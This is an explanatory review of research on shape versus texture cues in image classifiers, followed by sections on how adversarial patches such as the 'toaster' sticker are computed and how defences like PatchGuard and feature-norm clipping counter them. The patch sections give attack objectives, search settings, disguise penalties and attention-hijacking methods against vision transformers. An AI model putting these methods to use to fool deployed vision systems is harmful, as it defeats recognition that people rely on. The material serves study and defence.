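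The comparison between texture and local shape is less even than it looks in the table. The researchers found that a filter nearly identical to the one used in the test left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. If all of the texture had been removed, ResNet-50 might have lost much more than 20% of its accuracy.

Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these lines by drawing them over intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with shuffled tiles. With a 4 by 4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%. The lines explain a good part of the loss but not all of it. However, they also cut through some of the object's contours.

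The choice of photographs matters too. A ResNet-50 had classified most of them with great confidence. Across all thousand ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape was the more important cue in 88% of the categories. The model relied unusually little on local shape for some categories, including zebras, corn and stone walls.

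Reliance on texture also varies with what the images show. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, smoothing reduced the models' accuracy much more, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Cues that people cannot recognize

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. Participants identified the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42% of the time. In one image, elephant texture makes the outline of a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, clock texture hides a bear. People's shape bias of 95.9% is therefore probably partly due to textures they couldn't identify. Some of the networks' texture answers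 may likewise come from images that preserve little of the shape.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula for shape bias. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score, although it recognises both cues ten times as often. The score can also rise when a model gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape.

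This is a practical problem because networks often give wrong answers. The usual test considers only the 16 categories, so if a network's most probable answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, the test ignores "rabbit" and records "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all thousand ImageNet categories, the average CNN's answer matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

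Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, presents the two cues in separate images. It covers ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The shape images show only white contours on black, and the texture images only rearranged pieces from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each kind of image, a model's sensitivity is

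sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the position of the correct category in the model's ranking of all thousand. A correct first answer counts 1, a correct category in second place counts 0.5, and one in hundredth place counts 0.01.

ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape (0.563) and texture (0.568). VGG-16 scored 0.553 for shape and 0.667 for texture, and a BagNet with 33-pixel squares scored 0.239 and 0.801. The older ratio, shape bias, can be misleading for networks that have had adversarial training, which means they were trained on images altered to fool them. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for an ordinary one. But its sensitivity to both cues had fallen, to 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture.

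REFINED-BIAS measures how well a model can use shape and texture separately, but it doesn't test the model on images where the two conflict. The measured balance between them also depends on how difficult the chosen shapes and textures are. To validate the test, Kim and colleagues checked whether training methods meant to strengthen shape recognition raised the measured preference for shape. This check assumes that the training methods work as intended. Kim and colleagues report that Burgert and colleagues' method failed the same check.

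### The same tiles in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues directly measured whether a model recognizes an object from the arrangement of its parts, which none of these tests does. They used visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, they combined the changes that would make one arrangement look more like a wolf with those that would make the other look more like an elephant.

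The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so guessing would get about one pair in 81 right. Ignoring texture doesn't help, because both pictures contain the same tiles.

ResNet-50 classified 16.7% of the pairs correctly, and BagNets between 1% and 6%. A ViT trained with labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, trained on images and captions much as CLIP was, scored 77.8% with a ViT of the same size, although the two models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best models came close to the human score. Training on stylized images, which had greatly increased shape bias, made little or no difference on this test. Such training seems to reduce the use of texture without teaching a network much about how the parts of an object fit together.

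Doshi and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 represented a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles more similarly than two wolves made from different tiles. The reverse was true of EVA-CLIP, a large model trained with captions. The researchers also tested DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions and scored 61.1%, by restricting the exchange of information between tiles in one layer at a time. Its score fell sharply when tiles in the middle layers could draw only on near neighbours, but hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant tiles.

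All the anagrams imitate paintings, which could put a network trained on photographs at a disadvantage. SigLIP's captioned training pictures may include more paintings, so part of its lead could come from familiarity with the style. Familiarity does not as easily explain the difference in how ResNet-50 and EVA-CLIP represent the tiles, because that difference concerns which pictures a model treats as similar.

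Researchers disagree about whether the design of CNNs limits them to local evidence. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that neither more data nor different training will cure their texture bias, and that only new architectures can. The accompanying conference paper, *Position*, reports that standard CNNs consistently favour texture over global shape when the two conflict, even in minimal, tightly controlled images. The anagram scores after stylized training support this view. But modern training, with no change of architecture, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when an image's small tiles were out of order. The label-trained ViT's low anagram score also shows that letting every tile draw on every other isn't enough.

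### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text, so researchers can ask them about an image's shape or its texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports tests of several such models on cue-conflict images. When the question mentioned neither shape nor texture, the models often answered much as they did when asked for the shape. Asking for the texture changed their answers more. These models therefore lean towards shape by default, but their representations still contain texture information that a question can bring out.

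Training with language seems to contribute to the preference for shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models mostly followed texture on a new set of cue-conflict images, while models trained with help from language followed shape markedly more. Conflicting cues leave some doubt about such results, but Kim and colleagues found something similar with REFINED-BIAS. All three versions they tested of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, showed a statistically significant preference for shape. The older cue-conflict images had shown no clear preference across the three.

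According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), carefully worded prompts strongly influence a model's preference between some visual cues but have little effect on its preference between others. Giving the model worked examples consistently failed to change these preferences. The researchers had more success when they trained extra inputs and added them to the image tiles, without changing the model itself.

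### Preference under conflict and reliance in normal use

The findings of Geirhos and Burgert are easier to reconcile than their papers' titles suggest, because the two experiments measure different things. Geirhos measured preference, which is the cue a model follows when two cues disagree, while Burgert measured reliance, which is how much accuracy a model loses when one cue is missing and nothing contradicts the remaining cues.

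Suppose a classifier has only two categories, "cat" and "elephant", and adds up its evidence for each. A cat's shape adds 4 to the logit for "cat", and its fur adds 5. Elephant skin adds 5 to the logit for "elephant".

| Picture | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "elephant" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 9 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Cat without its texture | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Cat without its shape | 5 | 0 | 99% |
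| Cat with elephant skin | 4 | 5 | 27% |

Suppression tests and conflict tests can give different results for the same model, and both can be correct. If a model can identify an object from either shape or texture alone, removing one cue leaves its answer unchanged, so a suppression test would find almost no reliance on texture. But if the same model follows texture whenever the two cues disagree, a conflict test would find that it relies on texture every time.

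Some researchers now use the two tests together. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a model that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. The network then classified cue-conflict images by shape more often. Its accuracy also fell more steeply than an ordinary ResNet-34's when the researchers shuffled images in smaller and smaller tiles. Although the two tests agreed, Kihara and colleagues describe the cue-conflict result only as a change of preference, citing Burgert and colleagues' distinction.

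For patches, the cue a network prefers when cues conflict is more relevant. A sticker beside a banana leaves the banana unchanged but adds evidence for another category, and the network's answer depends on which evidence is stronger. Geirhos and colleagues were therefore right to test conflicting cues, although their images exaggerated the networks' preference for texture. A cue-conflict image also replaces the object's own texture and spreads the new one over the whole picture, whereas a patch must change the answer from a small area while the object keeps all its features.

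Older CNNs rely heavily on local evidence, which includes the shape of parts as well as texture, and make comparatively little use of how the parts are arranged. "Texture instead of shape" is therefore too simple a description even of these models. Many newer models rely less on local evidence, though MobileNetV3 did even worse than the basic ResNet-50 when an image's small tiles were out of order.

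A model can use shape better without using texture less. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, one ResNet-50 with modern training had a sensitivity of 0.83 to shape and 0.67 to texture, both higher than the ordinary network's. A model that uses shape well can also still be misled by some local cues. CLIP came closest to people overall in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, but it readily follows words written into a picture.

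## How was the adversarial patch made, and how well did it work?

Five researchers at Google made the sticker that changed a classifier's answer from "banana" to "toaster" and presented it at a workshop in December 2017. They built on several earlier attacks, each of which worked only under narrower conditions.

### Earlier attacks

The tiny changes that Szegedy and colleagues discovered normally have to be computed separately for each photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most photographs it is added to. The pattern still alters every pixel, so an attacker must be able to edit the image file.

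Kurakin and colleagues tested whether tiny changes to a photograph could still fool a network after printing. They took pictures of the printed photographs with a phone held roughly straight in front of them and gave these pictures to the CNN Inception v3. In their strongest test on randomly chosen photographs, each pixel value changed by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network misclassified about two-thirds of the altered prints, compared with a fifth of the unaltered ones. Targeted changes of the same size lost more of their effect. They cut the network's accuracy to 1% on the digital files but only to 60% on photographs of the prints, because printing and photographing destroyed much of the finer pattern.

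Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), confined the change to a small area but let it be visible. They computed colours for a pair of eyeglass frames meant to fool face-recognition networks, then printed them for about 22 cents. The frames covered about 6% of the face image. They made each pair for one wearer, using 30 to 50 photographs of that person. While searching for the colours, the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. A network trained to recognise ten people identified one of the male researchers as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. Another researcher was identified as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%, even with larger frames.

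In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues presented a more general way to cope with changes of view. Standard methods raise the probability of a wrong answer for one exact image, and the effect often disappears when the camera moves. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), raises the average probability across many random versions of the image, with different angles, distances and lighting. They used it to compute a surface pattern for a 3D-printed turtle and photographed the turtle 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two.

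The pattern on the turtle worked only for that turtle, just as the frames worked only for their wearer. Brown and colleagues wanted one patch that would work in any scene and position, for whichever category they chose. An attacker could then make a patch without knowing where anyone would use it, and share it online for others to print.

### The objective

Brown and colleagues gave up on hiding the change. Their patch replaces every pixel in one region with whatever colours work best, and leaves the rest of the picture alone. They defined the best patch as

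p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here p is a patch, x is a photograph, l is a location in it, and t is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size. The function A transforms the patch and pastes it into the photograph at that location, covering whatever was there. The target category is ŷ, for instance "toaster", and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives ŷ for the resulting picture. E is the average of this probability over random photographs, locations and transformations. The term argmaxₚ means "the patch for which this average is highest", and p̂ is that patch.

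The quantity inside the brackets is the usual training loss with its sign reversed and "toaster" as the label for every photograph. The optimization changes the pixels of the patch and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights.

The logarithm favors patches that work consistently. Suppose an uneven patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in nine placements and 0.01% in a tenth, while a steady patch gives it 70% in all ten. The uneven patch has the higher average probability, at 89%, but the steady patch has the higher average logarithm, at −0.36 compared with −0.93, so it is better by this measure.

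### The search for a patch

In the code that Brown and colleagues released, the patch starts as a plain grey disc. At each step, the program pastes the patch into each photograph in a small batch at a random position, with a diameter between 10% and 100% of the picture's width and a tilt of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction. It runs the classifier on the pictures and calculates the loss for "toaster". It then adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the loss, just as training adjusts weights, and repeats the process with new placements.

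The program ran for 500 steps to make a patch for a single network. For ResNet-50, the loss started at 15.8, which corresponds to a typical probability for "toaster" of about one in eight million. After 450 steps the loss was 3.3, a probability of about 4%. This average is low because it includes discs only a tenth as wide as the picture, which usually fail. The loss fluctuated because some batches contained smaller discs than others. A patch for five networks at once took 1,000 steps and about an hour.

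Averaging over many placements makes the patch portable. Changing one pixel might raise the logit for "toaster" when the patch is in the corner of a kitchen photograph, but lower it when the patch is in the middle of a beach photograph. Over many steps, such changes tend to cancel out, while changes that help in nearly every placement add up, so the final pattern depends little on any particular background, position or size. Similarly, a patch computed on several networks at once has to use patterns that raise the toaster logit in all of them, and those patterns are more likely to raise it in another network too.

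Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs larger changes to work across a wider range of transformations. They also point out that their method doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the chosen range. The released code varied the patch's position, size and tilt, but not the lighting or the camera's viewing angle.

### Tests on five networks

Brown and colleagues tested patches for "toaster" on five CNNs trained on ImageNet: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All of these dated from between 2014 and 2016, so the results describe the classifiers of that time. The researchers compared three kinds of patch:

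- a white-box single-model patch, computed on one network and tested on the same one
- a white-box ensemble patch, computed on all five networks together and tested on each of them
- a black-box patch, computed on four networks and tested on the fifth

As a control, the researchers pasted in a picture of a real toaster. A model is right to answer "toaster" when the image contains one, so the patch is only remarkable if it works better than the picture.

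For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test photographs and counted how often "toaster" became the most probable answer. They published the success rates only as graphs. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) estimated in *LaVAN* that a white-box patch had to cover roughly 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. A disc of that area is more than a third as wide as the picture, or about 80 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. The abstract of the Google paper says the patches work "even when the patches are small", which is true of their area but misleading about how large they look.

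The released code includes smaller trial runs, with discs half as wide as the picture, covering about 20% of its area. Each run used 16 photographs.

| Pasted picture | Network tested | "Toaster" was the top answer | "Toaster" was in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch computed on the same network | Xception | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Patch computed on four other networks | VGG-19 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
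| Picture of a real toaster | Inception v3 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Sixteen photographs are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and part of the difference could come from using a different network in each run. But the patches also worked far better than the real toaster in the larger tests. In one of the trial pictures, Inception v3 gave "unicycle" a probability of 94% although the toaster was clearly visible.

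Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because it is much more salient to the network than real objects are. Karmon and colleagues dispute this explanation.

### Disguised patches

The computed patch sometimes resembles its target category, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop version of their paper, so a person might guess its purpose. They therefore made disguised versions that looked like a tie-dye pattern, some with a mask in the shape of a peace sign. The code does this by adding a penalty to the loss:

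loss = −log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) + α‖p − p₀‖²

where p₀ is the tie-dye pattern and ‖p − p₀‖² adds up the squared differences between its pixels and those of the patch. A larger α keeps the patch closer to the pattern but leaves less freedom to raise the probability of "toaster".

The disguised patches kept much of their effect, but they had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the picture to succeed about as often as an undisguised patch covering 10%. A disc that size is about two-thirds as wide as the picture, so it is conspicuous even if nobody would recognize it as a toaster. Brown and colleagues doubted that attackers would always need a disguise, because many classifiers run without anyone checking each picture, and people who notice a strange sticker may take it for art.

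### The printed sticker

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on a standard colour printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, first without the patch and then with it. VGG-16's classification changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

This was a white-box attack, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch. The researchers also published a video of the demonstration, but they gave no success rate for a series of printed tests. The photographs show that the attack can work with paper and a camera, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it works than the 100 photographs of the turtle.

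The researchers claim in their introduction that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle, the type of classifier or the other objects in the scene. The patches worked on hundreds of random photographs, which is good evidence for the claim about other objects. The claim about classifiers holds only for larger patches. When the researchers tried the printed sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app whose network they had not used, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They thought this might be because, unlike Sharif and colleagues with their frames, they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well.

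The camera angle matters too. The paper includes a printable sticker, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. This is close to the 22.5 degrees of tilt in the released code, as expected, since the method prepares a patch only for the transformations in its search.

The attack also depends on the classifier giving one label to the whole picture. An object detector instead reports each object it finds and its location. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label the patch as a toaster without changing its answers for the rest of the scene. *DPatch* (2018) includes an example in which the detector Faster R-CNN still recognized all the objects in a picture after the researchers added the toaster patch.

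### Smaller patches under narrower conditions

A patch can be much smaller if it needs to work under fewer conditions. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that changed a single pixel in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and caused some error in most of them. That attack was untargeted, and it computed a new change for every picture.

Karmon and colleagues made targeted patches that covered only 2% of the picture. They used one network, Inception v3, and squares of 42 by 42 pixels in pictures of 299 by 299. Instead of maximizing the probability of the target category, they maximized the difference between two logits:

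z_target − z_original

This raises the score of the chosen category and lowers that of the correct one at the same time.

In their first experiment, the researchers computed each patch for one photograph and one position near a corner, away from the main object. They counted an attempt as successful if the network gave the target category a probability of at least 90%. The paper gives the success rate as 79% in one place and 75% in another. When they required only that the target category be the most probable, the rate was 91%.

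Moving one of these patches by a single pixel returned the network to its original answer with high confidence. In a different photograph, a patch failed unless the researchers also copied a border of the original picture around it. Both failures would be expected if a search that always uses the same placement produces patches that rely on the exact pixels nearby, and they show how much the averaging in the Google method contributes.

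Karmon and colleagues then added such averaging. At each step, they chose a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position, much as Brown and colleagues had, but without rotating or resizing the patch. They made patches for 14 target categories and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. Some patches used pixel values outside the range an image file can hold, which the researchers compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. The others used only ordinary pixel values.

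| Result on new photographs | Unrestricted values | Ordinary pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target category most probable | 89% | 74.1% |
| Target category at 90% or more | 43% | 28.3% |
| Original category no longer most probable | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the patches with ordinary values are comparable to the toaster sticker, and they still did well for their size. But the researchers tested them only on the network used to compute them, upright and at a fixed size, and never printed them. Covering 2% of the picture instead of 10% therefore doesn't mean that their method was five times as efficient.

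Success also depended heavily on both the patch's target category and the photograph's original category. On photographs of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time, but the "volcano" patch only 6%. On photographs of academic gowns, the baseball patch succeeded 18% of the time and the other 13 patches almost never did. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a category with distinctive local structure, such as a baseball, than one that depends on the overall form of a scene, such as a volcano. They had too few categories to test this properly, but it fits the evidence that CNNs of that period relied heavily on local features. Because success varied so much between targets, the results for "toaster" may not be typical.

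Computing a patch takes time, so later researchers prepared some in advance. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides patches computed on several networks with random transformations, along with 50,000 pictures that contain them. These allow quick tests of a classifier, but the result is only an estimate, because an attack computed on that classifier would usually be stronger. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still used ready-made patches to test ImageNet classifiers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers* (2025) that patches developed on CNNs can also transfer to vision transformers, though how well they transfer depends strongly on how the transformer was pre-trained.

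## How can a small patch outweigh the rest of the picture?

Brown and colleagues think the patch works because each training photograph has only one correct label. A network trained this way must learn to report the object that stands out most, and they believe the patch stands out far more than any real object.

The explanation would be circular if the only evidence of a patch's salience were the network's output. Karmon and colleagues looked for separate evidence in gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change to each pixel would affect a score. Their patches barely altered these maps. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found the same for ResNet-50, where a patch covering 0.5% of the picture accounted for about 0.5% of the total gradient.

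A gradient measures how much small changes to the image would change the model's output, so it can be small even for a patch that supplies most of the evidence for "toaster". Measuring the patch's contribution requires tracing how the network adds up its evidence.

### The arithmetic of averaging

ResNet-50 averages its last activations over 49 positions and then multiplies the averages by each category's weights. The order of these two steps makes no difference, so the network might as well compute a score at every position and average the scores:

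z_c = w_c · (1/49) Σₚ f(p) = (1/49) Σₚ w_c · f(p)

Here f(p) is the list of activations at position p, and w_c is the list of weights for category c. The formula leaves out a small constant. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) calls each term w_c · f(p) a local logit.

In an invented example with two categories, a banana adds 12 to the local logit for "banana" at each of 20 positions, which gives a logit of 20 × 12 / 49 = 4.90. A patch then covers four of those positions, removing the banana's evidence there and adding 100 to the local logit for "toaster" at each.

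| Picture | Logit for "banana" | Logit for "toaster" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana alone | 4.90 | 0 | "banana", 99.3% |
| Banana with patch | 3.92 | 8.16 | "toaster", 98.6% |
| Same, with no local logit above 20 | 3.92 | 1.63 | "banana", 90.8% |

The patch outweighs the banana even though four-fifths of the banana's evidence remains, because the patch's four values of 100 add up to 400 and the banana's sixteen values of 12 add up to only 192. Any patch value above 48 would have been enough. If each position were limited to 20, the patch would have to cover eight of the banana's positions to outweigh the rest, however strong its pattern.

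Brown and colleagues are right that the one-label rule turns the two objects into rivals. If the classifier instead gave each category an independent probability, using the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), "banana" would still get 98%, with "toaster" at almost 100%. In this example, averaging determines which object wins, rather than the one-label rule, because it lets a few extreme values outweigh many moderate ones.

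### How far a patch's influence reaches

Xiang and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real ResNet-50. They added patches covering 3% of the picture to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the network misclassified 99.9% of them. They also checked how often the category with the highest local logit was wrong. This happened at 59.9% of positions without the patch and 84.4% with it, an increase of about a quarter of all positions from a patch covering 3% of the pixels.

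They attribute this reach to the network's wide receptive fields, which put a patch within range of most positions wherever it is.

The other cause they identify is averaging. The patches tended to produce extremely large local logits for the wrong category, far above those for the correct one. Results on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, suggest that the size of these values matters, not only the number of affected positions. Under attack, 44% of positions still had the correct local answer, but the network as a whole classified fewer than 1% of the photographs correctly.

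A patch affects an area well beyond its own edges, but not the whole picture. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress how concentrated this influence is. Luo and colleagues had already shown that an activation depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field. In ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured a radius of strong influence of 71 pixels. Neighbouring positions in the last layer are 32 pixels apart, so a circle of that radius covers about 15 of the 49 positions, which agrees fairly well with the quarter that Xiang and colleagues found.

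This concentration helps explain why successful patches produce such large values. Yu and colleagues measured the norm, or length, of the list of activations at each position, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let f(p) be the list for the original photograph and d(p) the change that the patch makes to it. Even if every change points in the direction that helps the attacker most, the wrong category can win only if

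√2 × Σₚ ‖d(p)‖ > Σₚ ‖f(p)‖

The lengths of the changes must therefore add up to at least 71% of the lengths of the original lists. A real patch acts mostly on the positions around it, so the changes there have to be large, whereas a patch that affected all positions equally could reach this total with a moderate change at each. For patches covering 5% of the picture, Yu and colleagues calculated that the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the average original length. The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the weights for the two categories are unrelated, but the largest change did reach this size in 99.2% of their test images.

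The effect also grows from layer to layer. In an early block of ResNet-50, the change at the centre of the patch was about as large as the average original length, and in the last block it was 3.4 times as large.

### Masking suspicious regions

If wide receptive fields and plain averaging make a network vulnerable, changing both should protect it. PatchGuard, the defence that Xiang and colleagues built, is a test of this prediction as well as a practical proposal. Its main version starts from a BagNet, the network with which Brendel and Bethge classified pictures from small squares. The squares are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, which gives a grid of 26 by 26 positions. A patch p pixels wide can affect a window of at most w by w positions:

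w = (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where r is the width of the squares and s the distance between them. For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture, w is (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6. The patch can therefore affect no more than 36 of the 676 positions.

PatchGuard then replaces the plain average. For each category, it sets negative local logits to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that category, discards it and adds up the rest. It does this for every picture, with or without a patch. In the banana example, with a window of four positions, "toaster" would lose all its evidence. "Banana" would lose four more positions but keep a logit of 2.94, and would win with 95%.

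If an attacker adds more evidence for "toaster", PatchGuard becomes more likely to discard the window containing it. Xiang and colleagues prove that a wrong category can never end up with more evidence than it had outside the patch. They also calculate the least evidence that the correct category can keep. If this minimum is higher than the maximum for every wrong category, wherever the patch might be, no patch of that size can change the answer for that photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the defence classifies correctly with this guarantee.

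| Patch size | ImageNette, no patch | ImageNette, certified | ImageNet, no patch | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of pixels | 95.2% | 89.0% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| 2% of pixels | 95.0% | 86.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| 3% of pixels | 94.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

An undefended ResNet-50 classified at most 1% of photographs correctly under a 3% patch on either collection, so the improvement is large. But the defense greatly lowers accuracy on unpatched ImageNet photographs, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%. Nearly all of this loss comes from the small squares, since the BagNet reaches only 56.5% even without masking.

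Both changes seem to be necessary. With masking switched off, the BagNet's certified accuracy on ImageNette fell to zero. No guarantee is possible while a single position can contribute an unlimited amount, though some attacks might still fail. When Yu and colleagues added PatchGuard's masking to an ordinary ResNet-50, which has wide receptive fields, its accuracy under attack recovered only partially, from 0.3% to 33.8%.

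### Limiting each position's contribution

*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping local evidence, like the limit of 20 in the banana example, instead of discarding it as masking does. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the method passes each local logit u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A local logit of 100 becomes 0.999 and one of 1,000 becomes practically 1, so the attacker gains almost nothing from the increase. For patches covering 3% of the picture, Clipped BagNet had a certified accuracy of 45.9% on ImageNette, compared with PatchGuard's 83.0%. Part of the difference is that a capped patch still contributes to the total, but PatchGuard's networks also had extra training designed to raise certified accuracy.

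BagNets differ from ordinary networks in more than their receptive fields, since they cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. The method of Yu and colleagues, feature norm clipping, is a cleaner test because it leaves the network's design and its trained weights in place. After each block of layers, it compares the length of the list at every position with the average length. If a list is longer than α times the average, the method shortens it to that length without changing its direction:

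g(p) = f(p) × min(1, α × average length / ‖f(p)‖)

With α at 1.1, no position can be more than 10% above the average. The attackers knew about each defence and computed their "toaster" patches against the defended network.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| Masking | 67.0% | 33.8% |
| Feature norm clipping | 73.3% | 59.6% |

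This is strong evidence that extreme values cause much of a patch's effect in ordinary CNNs. Inception v3 improved just as much. Clipping isn't proven to stop every attack, though, so a better attack might lower these figures.

Two further results fit the explanation. Long, thin patches affect more positions, so they should depend less on extreme values at any one of them. A patch four times as wide as it was high lowered the clipped network's accuracy by about three percentage points more than a square one. Clipping also failed on a photograph of chocolate sauce. Yu and colleagues suspect that the sauce has too little visible texture to produce strong activations, so that even the weakened patch outweighed it.

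### How a patch captures attention in a vision transformer

Most ViTs take their representation from the extra list, called the class token, instead of averaging over positions. A patch can also dominate through self-attention, which determines how much each list affects the others.

In each layer, the model computes three shorter lists from every tile's list, called the query, the key and the value. The weight that tile i gives to tile j depends on the dot product of i's query with j's key:

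aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key. Tile i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ. The class token takes part in the same way.

Because of the exponential, a single large dot product can dominate these weights. Suppose a picture has 196 tiles and, for some query, every scaled dot product is zero. Each tile then has a weight of about 0.5%. If one tile's dot product rises to 5, its weight becomes 43%. At 10 its weight is 99%, and the other 195 tiles contribute almost nothing.

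An attacker wants one key to be the best match for all the queries at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is often possible. In some parts of a trained model, the queries lie close together in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving a single key towards the queries can make it the best match for nearly all of them. The attacker can do this with a smaller change to the tile when the weights that produce queries and keys are large, and training makes them large. In the first layer of one standard ViT, the combined query and key weights could stretch an input by a factor of up to 0.8 before training and up to 61 after.

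Standard attacks follow the gradient of the loss. They largely miss this weakness because the softmax typically makes the gradient through the attention weights about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a second objective that directly raises the dot products between the patch's key and the queries, before the softmax. They computed an untargeted patch for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and placed it in the top left corner, where it filled one tile, or 0.5% of a picture 224 pixels wide and 0.17% of one 384 pixels wide. The table gives accuracy for the version of the attack that targets the class token's query. DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone.

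| Model | No patch | Standard attack | With attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The attention objective made a large difference for some models and little for others. The comparison also favours ResNet-50, a CNN, because a patch in the corner affects fewer of its activations than one in the centre. But *Patch-Fool* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different attack on single tiles. Gu and colleagues did too, after giving DeiT-small and ResNet-50 the same training. In their test, a computed patch on one tile fooled DeiT-small in 61.5% of photographs and ResNet-50 in 30.6%.

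Gu and colleagues also damaged tiles with ordinary noise, blur and similar effects, and the ranking reversed. With 160 of the 196 tiles damaged, DeiT-small failed on 22.1% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 43.4%. The transformer gave damaged tiles less weight, so a pattern has to produce the right key to capture attention, not just look odd.

### Is attention really the cause?

Models without global attention can help test whether such attention makes ViTs easier to fool. Gu and colleagues trained MLP-Mixer, which cuts pictures into tiles as a ViT does but has no self-attention. Changing one tile fooled it in 31.4% of photographs, about the same rate as for ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer whose tiles exchange information only within small windows, was about as robust as the CNNs. DeiT also became more robust when its attention weights were flattened by dividing the dot products by a number greater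 than one before the softmax. The architectures differ in other ways too, but flattening changes only the attention weights, and all three results suggest that global attention makes ViTs easier to fool.

In these experiments, the patch usually did not take over completely. In DeiT-small, the patch's share of the gradient was about four times its share of the image area, but most of the gradient was still on the object. A patch can also fool the model through the values it passes on, without attracting unusual weight.

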